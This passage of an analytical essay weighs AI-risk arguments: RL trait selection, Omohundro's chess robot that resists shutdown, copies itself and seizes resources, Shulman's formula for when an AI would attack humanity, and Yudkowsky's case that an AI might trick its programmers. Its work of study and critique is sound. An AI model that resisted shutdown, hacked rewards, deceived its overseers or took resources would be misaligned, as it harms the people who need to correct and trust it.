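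The best case for the comparison is more limited. Builders select for ability by keeping what works and discarding what doesn't. They may be unable to select for goals in the same way, because a system with odd goals can pass the same tests as one with good goals. The machine's goals would then be more or less random, even though its intelligence was not. Yudkowsky's alchemist-like researchers, who accumulate working algorithms and simply expect friendliness, are in about this position.

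People now call this kind of reasoning a counting argument: most possibilities are bad, so the result will probably be bad. Gyges compares it to the creationist argument that a working protein could no more assemble itself than a tornado could assemble a Boeing 747. The fraction of proteins that work may well be tiny, but evolution modifies working proteins rather than trying proteins at random, and working proteins tend to resemble one another. The human proteins for seeing red and green, for example, are about 96 per cent similar. AI developers likewise start from systems they already have and train them on data that people produced.

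Gyges also points out that a literal random draw in modern AI would be a large untrained neural network, with its internal settings left at their random starting values. Such a network outputs noise or nothing and is harmless. The random-design claim avoids this result because it is about AGIs, but limiting the draw to AGIs excludes nearly all possible designs before the draw begins.

The essay goes too far in making counting the core of MIRI's position from the start. Gyges argues that builders needn't survey every possible mind, just as a civil engineer can know that a bridge will hold without listing every possible arrangement of steel and concrete, but Yudkowsky used nearly the same example for nearly the same purpose in 2006. Gyges has better support in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which calls the preferences of a mature AI "vanishingly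 unlikely" to match our own, however people train it. But this is a claim about training, so a critic has to answer it with facts about training. The essay also accepts that careless developers could cause a disaster, which leaves the careless-builder claim unrefuted.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope had already criticized counting arguments about neural networks in a 2024 post that Gyges recommends. They objected to the counting argument that a trained AI will probably be a schemer, one that behaves well in training only to protect other goals. They compared it to a parallel argument about ordinary learning. The great majority of functions that fit a network's training examples give wrong answers on new examples, which would seem to imply that trained networks will usually fail on new examples. Trained networks usually do well on them, so this kind of counting argument must be flawed.

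Defenders can reply that we should count a network's internal settings, which training adjusts, instead of its behaviours. Some behaviours correspond to vastly more settings than others, so a count of settings may correctly favour networks that handle new examples and may also favour networks with bad goals. This reply is reasonable, and the example of learning can't rule it out. But nobody can know how to weight the count without knowing which settings training tends to find, and researchers can study that directly.

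### Which traits training favours

Much of this research is about reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, predicts a model's motivations from whether a pattern of thought leads to behaviour that gets the pattern selected, and how likely the pattern was before selection began. Neither factor measures how common the pattern is among all possible minds.

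Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, worked out the mathematics for one training step. Let *s* be the score for some trait in each of the model's answers, let *T* be the average score, and let *ω* be the factor by which the step multiplies each answer's probability. The change in the average is then

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

This is the Price equation, which biologists use to model evolution. The first term is the covariance, which is positive if training favours answers that have the trait. The second term measures changes in the score of the same answer, and is zero for traits that an observer can identify from the answer itself. Suppose half of a model's answers are flattering, and a training step multiplies the probability of those by 1.2 and of the rest by 0.8. Flattery then rises from 50 to 60 per cent, and the covariance is exactly 0.1.

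Training can strengthen a trait that the reward function does not specify. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a hint in each question about what another person had suggested. They rewarded only correct answers. When the hints in training were right at least half the time, the models ended up following almost every wrong hint in later tests. The researchers had neither asked for this deference nor picked it at random. It was present before training and correlated with reward. In a simpler simulation, a trait could not grow if none of the available answers showed it, however useful it would have been.

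This last result counts against the random-design claim, because most of mind design space consists of minds that no training run will ever come near. It is less reassuring about traits that are merely rare. If one answer in 1,000 shows a trait and each training step doubles its odds, more than half of answers will show it after ten steps. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that a behaviour's frequency in a language model before reinforcement learning helped predict its frequency afterwards, but that the frequency could change dramatically. Predictions of the change improved when they included how much the reward favoured the behaviour. A related formula, with one constant fitted on a single run, predicted gains in reward across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79.

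Teun van der Weij and colleagues, from four organisations including OpenAI and Anthropic, developed a more general framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their "Trait Selection Decomposition" measures the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. They wanted to quantify these pressures because qualitative arguments dominate the debate about such changes. *Physics of RL*, a study of a toy mathematical model, hypothesises that more varied training makes one particular trait, reasoning about how to get reward, more likely to emerge. In the model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

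Researchers have also looked for reward-seeking in real models. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of a model from different stages of its reinforcement learning and taught each that its grader and some other authority, such as its users, favored different things. They then tracked how the model's preference for pleasing one or the other changed during training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same test on Olmo 3, an open model, and concluded that reinforcement learning had not made it a reward seeker.

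Traits also spread from one situation to another in ways that counting possible AGIs would not predict. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes two experiments with very different results. In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it became malicious in general, recommending theft and expired medicines. In August 2026 Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. It learned to cheat on graded tasks, but it still refused to help with terrorism, like any other Claude. The exception was when a prompt told it that it would be graded on helping.

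Good behaviour can also spread. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI, rewarded a model for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios, and it improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training had not covered. The improvement persisted under adversarial pressure. But a model that has mainly learned to please graders might do well on many of the same benchmarks.

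## Omohundro's argument that AGI is dangerous without precautions

Steve Omohundro's argument begins with a robot that engineers deliberately built to play chess and that pursues exactly this goal, rather than with a random mind. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute version of the argument he gave in March 2008, Omohundro predicted that a carelessly designed chess robot would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. It would act like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess." He thought this behavior would follow from having a goal and being good at pursuing it, without anyone programming it.

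### The chess robot, step by step

Omohundro used "AI" to mean a system that has goals and takes the actions it predicts will best achieve them. He often wrote about what such a system "wants", but his argument doesn't depend on it having feelings. The system only has to compare possible futures and choose the one that scores best by its goal.

A capable enough robot can change its own software or hardware. A better search algorithm would help it in every later game, and because a machine may last indefinitely, the total gain could be enormous. The robot therefore has a strong reason to look for improvements, but also to study itself carefully first, since a botched change could stop it from ever playing again.

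The chess robot's designers might lock it out of its own code or make it averse to changing that code. Omohundro expected an intelligent system to treat the lock as a problem to solve so that it could play better chess. The aversion might also fail, because the robot could build a separate, improved machine without changing its own code. He thought that efforts to prevent self-improvement were probably hopeless and that people should try to steer it instead.

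Next, the robot has reason to work out what its goal is and write it down clearly, to ensure that its future versions still play chess. The goal might only be implicit in how a complicated piece of code behaves, and a later change to the code could then alter the goal by accident.

Most systems also have to weigh one goal against another. If the robot's owners want it to play checkers as well, it must decide how much time to give each game. A utility function settles such questions by giving every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. When the outcome is uncertain, the robot multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

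EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is an action and *o* stands for each of its possible outcomes. Suppose utility is the number of games won. Studying a new opening takes time in which the robot would have won 4 games, but it has a 30 per cent chance of bringing 20 extra wins. The expected gain is 0.3 × 20 − 4 = 2 wins, so the robot studies the opening.

Omohundro argued that a self-improving system would come to choose in this way even if its designers had built it differently. In his example, a traveller prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Starting in Memphis, the traveller will go to Chicago, then to New York, then back to Memphis, and can repeat the loop indefinitely. If each trip costs $10, the traveller loses $30 each round and gains nothing. No utility function can describe these preferences, because it would have to give Memphis a higher number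 than New York, New York a higher number than Chicago, and Chicago a higher number than Memphis.

The expected utility theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern covers a much wider range of preferences. Omohundro used it to argue that any agent that does not act as if it maximised expected utility can lose resources and get nothing in return. Evolution and markets select only against weaknesses that a competitor is currently exploiting, but a self-improving AI could look for all its weaknesses and remove them in advance. Omohundro had already argued in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007) that self-improvement makes systems converge on maximising expected utility.

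Once the robot has a utility function, it has reason to protect that function from change. Omohundro imagined an arsonist altering the utility function of a book-loving agent so that it loves burning books. By the agent's original standards, this would be far worse than if it stopped working. In Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later restatement of the argument, the chess robot resists even a change made without malice, such as an attempt to make it play checkers as well.

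The robot must also protect the way it measures success. If it keeps a count of its wins in memory, it could increase that number much more quickly by changing it directly than by playing chess. This is the best strategy if its utility is the number itself, but if its utility is the number of games it really wins, it can foresee that it would win fewer games if it tampered with the count. Omohundro's real-world example of the danger was Eurisko, a 1976 AI program that rated its own rules by how often they contributed to good results. One rule earned a very high rating even though it did nothing but find highly rated rules and add itself to the list of rules that had proposed them.

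Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, wrote that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood that a machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play when it is off. Suppose the machine expects to win 10,000 more games if it keeps running. If resisting shutdown has a 50 per cent chance of success and uses up the equivalent of 100 wins either way, the machine can expect a net 4,900 wins from resisting, compared with none if it allows the shutdown. It would therefore prefer to resist even without a fear of death.

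Finally, every computation and physical action requires space, time, matter and usable energy, so having more of these helps with almost any goal. Omohundro noted that an AI could get them through exploration and trade, or through theft, fraud and murder. An AI whose utility function counts only chess games would have a reason to prefer trade only if it led to more chess. He thought the related drive to use resources efficiently was mostly good, since it would lead to better algorithms and less waste.

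### The exceptions

Omohundro allowed for exceptions to these drives. A system with a false picture of the world, for instance, might become less rational and do better by luck. A system whose utility includes the welfare of another might give away some of its computing resources, although this would leave it less able to work out the best action.

Omohundro also described three kinds of system that would have reason to change their own utility functions. The first has a utility function that rewards it for the time its stored utility function equals zero, so it does best by rewriting the function as zero, after which it has no reason to act. The second is so short of memory that it deletes a part of its utility function it is unlikely to need. The third adds a preference for revenge and reveals this to an opponent to deter an attack. He considered the first two unlikely in practice but found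 the third more interesting, and credited it to Carl Shulman.

The robot can also build helpers with goals unlike its own, such as a machine that only looks for better ways to sort data. This ability to create machines with different goals can defeat a precaution. Omohundro imagined designers who try to prevent a robot population explosion by making every robot want only one child. Unless they write the rule very carefully, a robot could have one child that wants many children.

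### What the paper does and doesn't claim

Omohundro's claim about AI systems "of any design" covered neural networks, genetic algorithms and theorem provers, but only if they were powerful enough, and he assumed they had some ability to foresee the consequences of their actions. An ordinary chess program searches only through board positions, which don't include its power switch. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post by Responsible Intelligent Systems at Utrecht University, made roughly this objection, arguing that such a program's goal has no meaning outside the space it searches.

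The objection is correct about ordinary chess programs, but Omohundro's robot has a model of the world that includes itself. He contributed to the confusion by saying in his talk that his conclusions applied to almost every sufficiently powerful system, including all the systems that speakers had discussed at the conference, once they had learned and improved themselves enough. This leaves open whether a particular system would ever get that far.

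Omohundro's qualification "unless explicitly counteracted" makes the paper a good source for the careless-builder claim, at least in a weak form. If builders ignore the drives, an advanced system will probably behave in harmful ways, even if they gave it a harmless goal. The chess robot's makers gave it the goal they chose, so Goertzel's reply about random minds doesn't affect the argument.

But Omohundro gave no probability that humanity would go extinct. He came closest when he warned against systems far more powerful than all others, because human groups with too much power had often committed genocide. He thought several obvious precautions would fail, including locks and carelessly written time limits, but he didn't think all precautions would. He called for a science of "utility engineering" to design utility functions with good consequences, a "universal constitution" of basic rights,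 and institutions that make individuals pay for the harm they cause. None of these requires a proof of friendliness. Goertzel could have accepted the whole paper and kept building AGI, as long as he took the drives seriously.

### From drives to catastrophe

A machine can have a reason to acquire resources without having a good enough reason to fight people for them. Shulman, who co-wrote SIAI's 2010 statement, examined this distinction in a paper for the institute. *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (Shulman 2010) argued that an AI indifferent to people would compare what it expects from cooperation with what it expects from aggression, including the possibility of losing.

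The comparison is easy to write down. Let *p* be the chance that an attack succeeds, *W* the AI's utility if it wins, *L* its utility if it loses, and *C* its utility if it cooperates. Attacking is better for the AI if

pW + (1 − p)L > C

which is the same as p > (C − L) / (W − L), provided that winning is better than losing. If winning is worth 100, losing 0 and cooperation 20, the AI should attack whenever its chance of success is above 20 per cent. If cooperation is worth 90, it should attack only if the chance is above 90 per cent. An AI that is certain to win will attack for any gain at all.

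Shulman concluded that the drives are less threatening when an AI could plausibly overcome humanity but would not be certain to. Such an AI has less reason to attack, and an attack is less likely to succeed. If nobody knows how to make a robustly safe AI, builders could still reduce the risk by making one whose demands people can satisfy with few resources. People could also make credible commitments that narrow the gap between what the AI gets by cooperating and what it would get by winning.

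These remedies are for an AI that isn't Friendly, let alone provably Friendly. They would have been pointless if everyone at SIAI had thought that an AGI without a proof of Friendliness left humanity with practically no chance. But it is harder than it sounds to build an AI with modest demands. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) gives the example of an AI told to clean a single room, which might consume a large share of the world's resources by repeatedly checking its work to eliminate any possibility of error.

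The argument from Omohundro's drives to human extinction therefore needs at least five premises. Builders must have failed to counteract the drives, and the AI's goals must give people little or no weight. The AI must have a good enough chance of winning, and winning must be worth more to it than trade. It must then take something that people need to survive. If each premise has an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 33 per cent. For extinction to be as likely as not, each would need a chance of about 87 per cent.

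The premises about winning and trade become much more likely to be true as the AI gains power relative to everyone else. After a hard takeoff, they might be close to certain. If AIs improve gradually, many might reach the range where Shulman thought cooperation had a good chance, and people would have time to notice which ones were dangerous.

### Whether real systems would maximise utility

Critics have often objected that real systems needn't be utility maximisers. Richard Loosemore, another AI researcher, doubted that anyone would build a highly intelligent machine around one rigid goal. In *AI prediction case study 5*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh separated two versions of Omohundro's thesis. They considered it nearly certain that an ordinary AI design *could* develop the drives, but found that claiming it very likely *would* required extra assumptions. The analysis also appears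 in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014).

They objected mainly to the step from "exploitable" to "will become an expected-utility maximiser". Calculating the expected utility of every action takes far too much computation, as Omohundro admitted, so a real system gets only part of the benefit. Becoming a maximiser can also be dangerous by the system's own standards. A maximiser sacrifices anything that its utility function leaves out, and a system that doesn't fully understand its own values might permanently lose some of them by writing them down too early. A system that is exploitable in theory may also lose little in practice. People buy overpriced extended warranties, but few of them pay to travel in circles forever. Finally, a group of agents might agree not to become ruthlessly rational, to stay on good terms.

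They also used people as evidence. Some people want to improve themselves, which Omohundro cited in his favour, but many don't, and some turn down powerful careers or damage their minds for pleasure. One reader replied that giving up some rationality for pleasure isn't a counterexample, since rationality is only useful as a means to what one wants. This is a good reply to that example, but it also shows how easily almost any behaviour can be made to fit the theory. Armstrong and his co-authors pointed out that any series of decisions maximises *some* utility function, if the function is complicated enough, so calling a system a maximiser predicts very little unless we know something about its goals.

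In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, the philosopher Adam Bales later examined the argument from exploitation in detail and concluded that it fails. This weakens Omohundro's case, but only partly. Omohundro's conclusion about shutdown requires only a system that wants something to happen in the future, recognises that it can't bring this about while switched off, and acts accordingly. A robot with slightly circular preferences could do all of that. He most needs a strict maximiser for his conclusion that the machine will go to any length, because an agent satisfied with a good result may not think another thousand wins are worth a fight.

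### A formal model of resource-taking

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) expressed part of Omohundro's argument mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Both worked with MIRI, as SIAI was called by then. They called a goal instrumental if it is useful for reaching other goals, and called an instrumental goal convergent if a wide range of agents would pursue it.

Their model divides the universe into regions. At each step an agent chooses an action in every region, and the resources it holds determine which actions are available. Its total utility is the sum of the utilities it gets from the final state of each region:

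U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent is indifferent to a region if its state makes no difference to this sum. The question is whether the agent will leave such a region alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares defined a "cheap lunch" as a series of actions that yields a new resource and gives back whatever it used. For example, solar panels eventually generate as much energy as it took to make them.

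They proved that every best strategy takes resources from a region if the agent is indifferent to that region and a cheap lunch there provides resources that let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without outside resources. A further theorem shows that an agent that cares somewhat about the region will still take resources from it if the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose in the region.

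They illustrated this with a toy world, the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of cells containing 0 or 1. The agent can burn a cell, which permanently destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose there are two regions of four cells, one that the agent doesn't care about and one that it does, which contains only 0s. If it leaves the first region alone, the best it can do is burn two cells in the second and use the energy to change the other two to 1s. If it burns the whole first region, it can change all four cells in the second to 1s.

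An agent that cares about the region can still endanger it. If the agent values 1s there too, it will burn or change nearly every 0, regardless of what the inhabitants prefer. Benson-Tilsen and Soares inferred that a powerful agent puts people at risk if it ignores them or if it cares about the wrong features of their world.

The model is useful against some hopeful arguments. One is that a powerful AI would leave the Earth alone because space has so much energy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answered that the AI could take from both, unless exploiting the Earth used more resources than it yielded. They estimated that each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day and holds about a hundred million joules in living matter. Another hopeful argument is that trade is as useful as seizure. In the model, the agent trades only as long as trade brings more than force, which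 agrees with Shulman's comparison.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledged that their theorems depend on strong assumptions. The agent is assumed to find the best possible strategy, which would require it to know more or less everything. It stands outside the physical world, so the model can represent its "death" only crudely. It can deal with rivals only if it can already predict what they will do. The result about seizing resources follows fairly directly from the premise that the resources are available and worth taking. Benson-Tilsen and Soares called the theorems mathematically easy and did not intend them to be surprising.

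They concluded that powerful systems won't avoid such incentives "by default", but not that such systems are necessarily dangerous. They said builders could avoid making strong maximisers or could choose goals that give the machine the right incentives toward people, but warned that it was not yet clear how to do either reliably. This conclusion again supports a claim about what happens without precautions and leaves open how good the precautions have to be.

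### Recent criticism

Much of the recent philosophical criticism is about the difference between something being useful to an agent and the agent pursuing it. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, an essay on the EA Forum, credits the philosopher Dmitri Gallow with separating the thesis that power is instrumentally valuable from the thesis that agents will seek it. For example, most cooks never try to take over a neighbour's kitchen, even though a bigger kitchen would help almost all of them.

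Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argued that the conclusion that AI will disempower humanity requires a strong version of the convergence thesis, which none of the leading defences establishes. Power might be useful for most goals even if most AIs would not seek enough of it, by harmful enough means, to endanger everyone. He had already criticised the mathematical defences, including Benson-Tilsen and Soares's, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. His criticism mostly does not affect Omohundro's more modest claim about careless design, since a robot can steal and resist shutdown without disempowering humanity.

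A further difficulty is that "more power" often has no meaning until we know what the agent wants. A laboratory gives more power than a television station to an agent that wants to cure a disease, but the station gives more to one that wants to change public opinion. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, found some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but thought this problem might limit its use for prediction. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because an agent that controls everything can have both the laboratory and the station. So for Tarsney, as for Shulman, the danger depends heavily on how far ahead of everyone else the AI is. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, raised the related problem that these arguments need an account of what it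 means to "promote" a goal.

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) criticized the claim that an agent will have a drive to preserve its goals. They denied that instrumental rationality requires this, because a chess robot that switches to checkers no longer has the goal of playing chess, and so never fails to pursue a goal it has. They may be right about what rationality requires, but Omohundro was predicting what a machine would do if it ranked its options by their effect on future chess. Such a machine will rank the switch very low while it is deciding whether to make it.

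Salib disputed the claim that AIs would be driven to improve themselves. He argued that an AI that builds a more capable successor faces the same danger as people who build a more capable AI. In his example, an AI that makes paperclips creates a more powerful AI to collect steel, and the new AI starts to dismantle the hardware that its creator runs on. Giving the successor the same goal may not help, because if each AI gets credit only for the paperclips it makes itself, the two are rivals. Salib thought that AIs would probably recognise this danger before they could solve it, and would therefore put off improving themselves.

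Salib predicted that progress would level off temporarily at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". Continued progress doesn't refute him, because people, not AIs, have mostly decided whether to train more capable models. His argument also depends on Omohundro's other drives, since a more capable successor threatens an AI only if it protects itself and competes for resources. If Salib is right, a hard takeoff is less likely, but Omohundro's chess robot will still resist being turned off.

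## Yudkowsky's argument that good intentions do not make an AGI safe

The builders in Yudkowsky's chapter on AI risk want a machine that is good for people and believe they have made one, whereas the builders of Omohundro's chess robot never thought about what it might do besides play chess. Yudkowsky writes that not knowing how to build a friendly AI is "not deadly, of itself". Builders who know they don't know how can wait or keep their machine weak, but those who wrongly think they have succeeded see no reason to do either.

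Yudkowsky compared the AI to a button. Few people would press a button that they knew would cause a global catastrophe, but they might well press it if they were confident that it did something else. He thought that people were unusually prone to this kind of false confidence about AI. In 2006, AI researchers had a reputation for making promises and failing to deliver on them. Difficulty alone did not explain this, because making a star out of hydrogen is also very hard, yet astronomers have no reputation for promising stars and failing to deliver them. He concluded that people easily believe they understand AI much better than they do.

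AI's reputation for failing to deliver is out of date now that it can do much of what researchers once promised. But success at making machines capable is little evidence of success at making them friendly. An unfriendly program may please its makers for years, whereas one that isn't intelligent disappoints them at once.

Yudkowsky divided the mistakes of well-meaning builders into two rough kinds. In a philosophical failure, they try to build the wrong thing, so nobody benefits even if it works. He gave the example of the early communists, many of them honest idealists who could not yet learn from Soviet Russia. A programmer with similar hopes might build communism into an AI. An AI that learns well could correct a programmer's factual error, such as the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth, but it would have no way to reconsider communism, because the programmer had given it a fixed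 decision without the reasons for it.

In a technical failure, the code does not do what its programmers think it does. Yudkowsky's example of this started an argument that lasted for years.

### The smiling faces

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, proposed in 2001 that intelligent machines should love people. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their values, so that human happiness reinforced whatever behaviour had led to it.

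Yudkowsky imagined a neural network that had learned to tell smiling faces from frowning ones, and asked whether it would also classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smiling face. An AI whose goal was to produce what this network classified as smiles would seem to work well at first, because a weak AI can produce smiles only by pleasing people. Once it was far more intelligent than its programmers and could build things molecule by molecule, it might fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces.

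A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms. If each tiny face takes a million atoms, that is enough for 5 × 10^19 faces, or about six billion for every person alive. If the AI values all the faces equally, making real people smile adds almost nothing to its total compared with making tiny faces.

Yudkowsky also told a story, which he warned might be apocryphal, about the US Army. Researchers trained a neural network on 50 photos of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 photos of trees without tanks. They then tested it on another 100 photos they had kept back, and it classified every one correctly. The Pentagon later found that it did no better than chance. All the tank photos had been taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The test hadn't revealed the mistake because the test photos had the same flaw.

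### Hibbard's objection

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to reason. He argued that Yudkowsky's example required an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one. He pointed out that even simple neural networks could learn this difference, and that he had never said his machines would use the army's kind of network.

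Yudkowsky (2006), in *Two draft papers*, an email to several mailing lists, answered that people tend to judge how stupid a result is by how far it is from what they want. He argued that even a network the size of a galaxy would make the same mistake about the tanks if it learned from the same photos. An AI is its code, so it isn't given that code to review and return if the code does the wrong thing. By the time the AI could make molecular smiley faces, the sheer number of smiles would far outweigh its programmers' frowns.

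Yudkowsky gave a fuller answer two years later in *Magical Categories*. He agreed that any machine can tell that two pictures are different. Putting a new picture into the category the programmers had in mind is much harder, because their examples don't determine the category. If three yes-or-no features describe every possible object, there are 8 objects and 2^8, or 256, ways of sorting them into smiles and non-smiles. After a programmer labels 5 of the objects, 8 ways of sorting remain, and each unlabelled object counts as a smile in half of them. Yudkowsky used black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels. There are 2^65,536 such images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them.

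A count like this doesn't show which category a learner will choose, and real learners do well on most new examples. Yudkowsky's better point was that new technology creates cases unlike any old ones. An AI could study any number of pictures of living and dead people from Ancient Greece without learning whether to switch off the life support of a patient with severe brain damage, since nobody in Ancient Greece was on life support. A molecular smiley face is obviously not a smile to Hibbard because he knows what he wants the machine to do. If he were classifying paintings, he might say that the Mona Lisa, who is only paint, is obviously smiling.

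Hibbard's objection is a weak defence of his own 2001 design, in which "relatively simple machines" learn to recognise happiness and engineers then make the result permanent, so the part that recognises happiness would not improve as the rest of the AI did. In 2004 he proposed a version that keeps learning, with people's agreement reinforcing its idea of happiness. This is an improvement, because people could reject the tiny faces as soon as the AI proposed them. Yudkowsky thought it would only lead the AI to mass-produce things resembling programmers who say "Yes, that's happiness!" Who is right depends largely on whether the AI still accepts correction once it is powerful enough to refuse.

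Recognising smiles perfectly wouldn't be enough either. An AI that counted only real human faces could wire them into permanent smiles and then copy them. Hibbard's proposal was better than the version Yudkowsky attacked because it also included voices and body language, but a powerful AI could fake those too.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that the few smiles the AI gets by pleasing its programmers would hardly matter to it, so its main reason to behave well would be to trick them. In his contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Yudkowsky added that the early results would look like experimental confirmation of the method. Careful testing could therefore make a team more confident in a method that doesn't work.

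### Knowing what people meant

Yudkowsky returned to the exchange in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), a paper for a conference on artificial general intelligence. As quoted in Loosemore's *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), he thought that people like Hibbard imagined a ghost in the machine, a being with its own good sense that reads the code and reinterprets it kindly. A superintelligent AI might know exactly what its programmers meant, but it would act on this knowledge only if something in its code made it do so. Similarly, people understand that natural selection made sex feel good because it leads to children, but they use contraception anyway.

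As a remedy, Yudkowsky liked the idea of an AI that checks its code against what its programmers meant, but he warned that they could get this instruction wrong too. If they told the AI to maximise their satisfaction with the code, the easiest way for it to do so might be to rewire their brains.

Loosemore thought all such stories were incoherent. In one of them, an AI that is supposed to maximise human pleasure puts everybody on a dopamine drip. Its programmers protest that its reasoning has gone badly wrong. The AI must know this is possible, since its concepts are vague, its probabilities contain errors and it has to cut its calculations short. If it replies that it doesn't care, it is treating its conclusions as infallible while knowing they are not. Loosemore called this assumption the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, and argued that no superintelligence could tolerate the contradiction.

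His argument depends on the AI's goal. If the goal is pleasure as people understand it, the protest is good evidence that the drip won't achieve it, and an AI that ignores the protest is reasoning badly. If the goal is the amount of dopamine in human brains, the protest is evidence only that the programmers would have preferred a different goal. The AI can admit every weakness on Loosemore's list and still be right that the drip raises dopamine. It isn't contradicting itself, and its builders may have given it that goal by accident.

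Loosemore also asked why an AI that has to check with its programmers before acting would rewire their brains before checking. This objection is better because a rule against acting without approval is different from a goal of getting as much approval as possible, and Yudkowsky's example shows only that the goal is dangerous. The builders would still have to define "acting" and "approval" and might do so badly, but Yudkowsky didn't show that they would.

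Loosemore blamed the stories on designs in which an AI reasons logically from explicit statements and maximises a utility function. He preferred systems in which huge numbers of small elements adjust to one another to satisfy many weak constraints at once, so that no single faulty line can ruin the system's values. He noted that nobody had built a logical AI with human-level abilities, whereas about seven billion human minds already worked the other way. Today's neural networks are closer to the design he preferred. But some people have terrible values, so this kind of design doesn't guarantee good ones.

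He was least convincing when he predicted that even a badly designed logical AI would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safe, because an AI whose real goal is dopamine has no reason to do that. He also presented the warnings as predictions of almost unavoidable harm, although the passage he quoted from Omohundro begins "Without special precautions".

### How one missing value could ruin the future

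Careful builders would probably avoid a goal as crude as counting smiles. Yudkowsky's thesis that value is fragile should worry them more, because it implies that nearly correct values can be as bad as crude ones.

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argued that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals in detail, along with the standards people use to revise them. He described three minds that have nearly all human values. One lacks only boredom, so it replays a single highly optimised experience forever. Another has the right feelings but doesn't care whether they are about anything real, so it feels as if it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. The third makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so nobody enjoys them. He wasn't sure the third mind was possible.

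Yudkowsky claimed that more than one kind of omission would be this harmful, but not that every omission would. He admitted that the post mostly stated a conclusion, and estimated that the argument for it relied on three-quarters of his earlier posts.

Yudkowsky argued that an intelligent mind need not get bored, even though boredom encourages exploration. An efficient agent, he said, explores only as much as it needs to and then repeats the best thing it has found. In a LessWrong discussion of *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, the longer version of his 2011 paper, a commenter objected that efficient optimisers do show boredom while much remains unexplored. Another asked whether that was like saying that optimisers experience hunger if they need to eat to live. Yudkowsky's claim and the first commenter's are compatible. An agent with 1,000 hours might try each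 of 100 activities for an hour, which would look like curiosity, and then spend the other 900 hours on its favourite.

The complexity of value thesis is about how much information it takes to specify human values, while the fragility thesis is about how much worth is lost if the specification is slightly wrong. In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky defined complexity as the claim that an AI's preferences would have to contain a large amount of data for it to do the right thing without looking at humans any further.

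If someone wishes for their mother to get out of a burning building, she might come out horribly burned or dead. *Value is complex and fragile*, a popular statement of the argument, raises the question of whether a frozen head would count as a person, and concludes that no wish smaller than an entire human value system is safe. In the abstract of his 2011 paper, Yudkowsky recommended detailed learning from human values, so programmers would not have to write out all their values by hand. He called Friendly AI solvable, though not trivially so.

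A complex thing isn't necessarily fragile. Someone who dials nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly doesn't reach a person who is 90 per cent similar to the right one, but one LessWrong commenter pointed out that a phone book that loses one number in ten is still 90 per cent intact. The commenter thought human values were more like the phone book, since someone who stops enjoying fishing is still almost the same person.

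The difference matters enormously to a careful team. Suppose that there are 100 human values and that the team has a 95 per cent chance of capturing each one, independently of the others. Let *v* be 1 for a value that the team captures and 0 for one that it misses. If every value is indispensable, the worth of the future is

V = v₁ × v₂ × … × v₁₀₀

and the chance that it isn't zero is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of success, the team would need to be about 99.9 per cent reliable on each value. If the values simply add up, the worth of the future is

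V = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v₁₀₀) / 100

and the same team can expect to keep 95 per cent of it. Yudkowsky's claim is somewhere in between, since he thought that only some values were indispensable. If there are ten of these, the team has about a 60 per cent chance of capturing them all.

His examples don't show how many there are. Each one also removes a whole value, whereas a careful team that has studied human values for years seems more likely to include boredom but get it slightly wrong.

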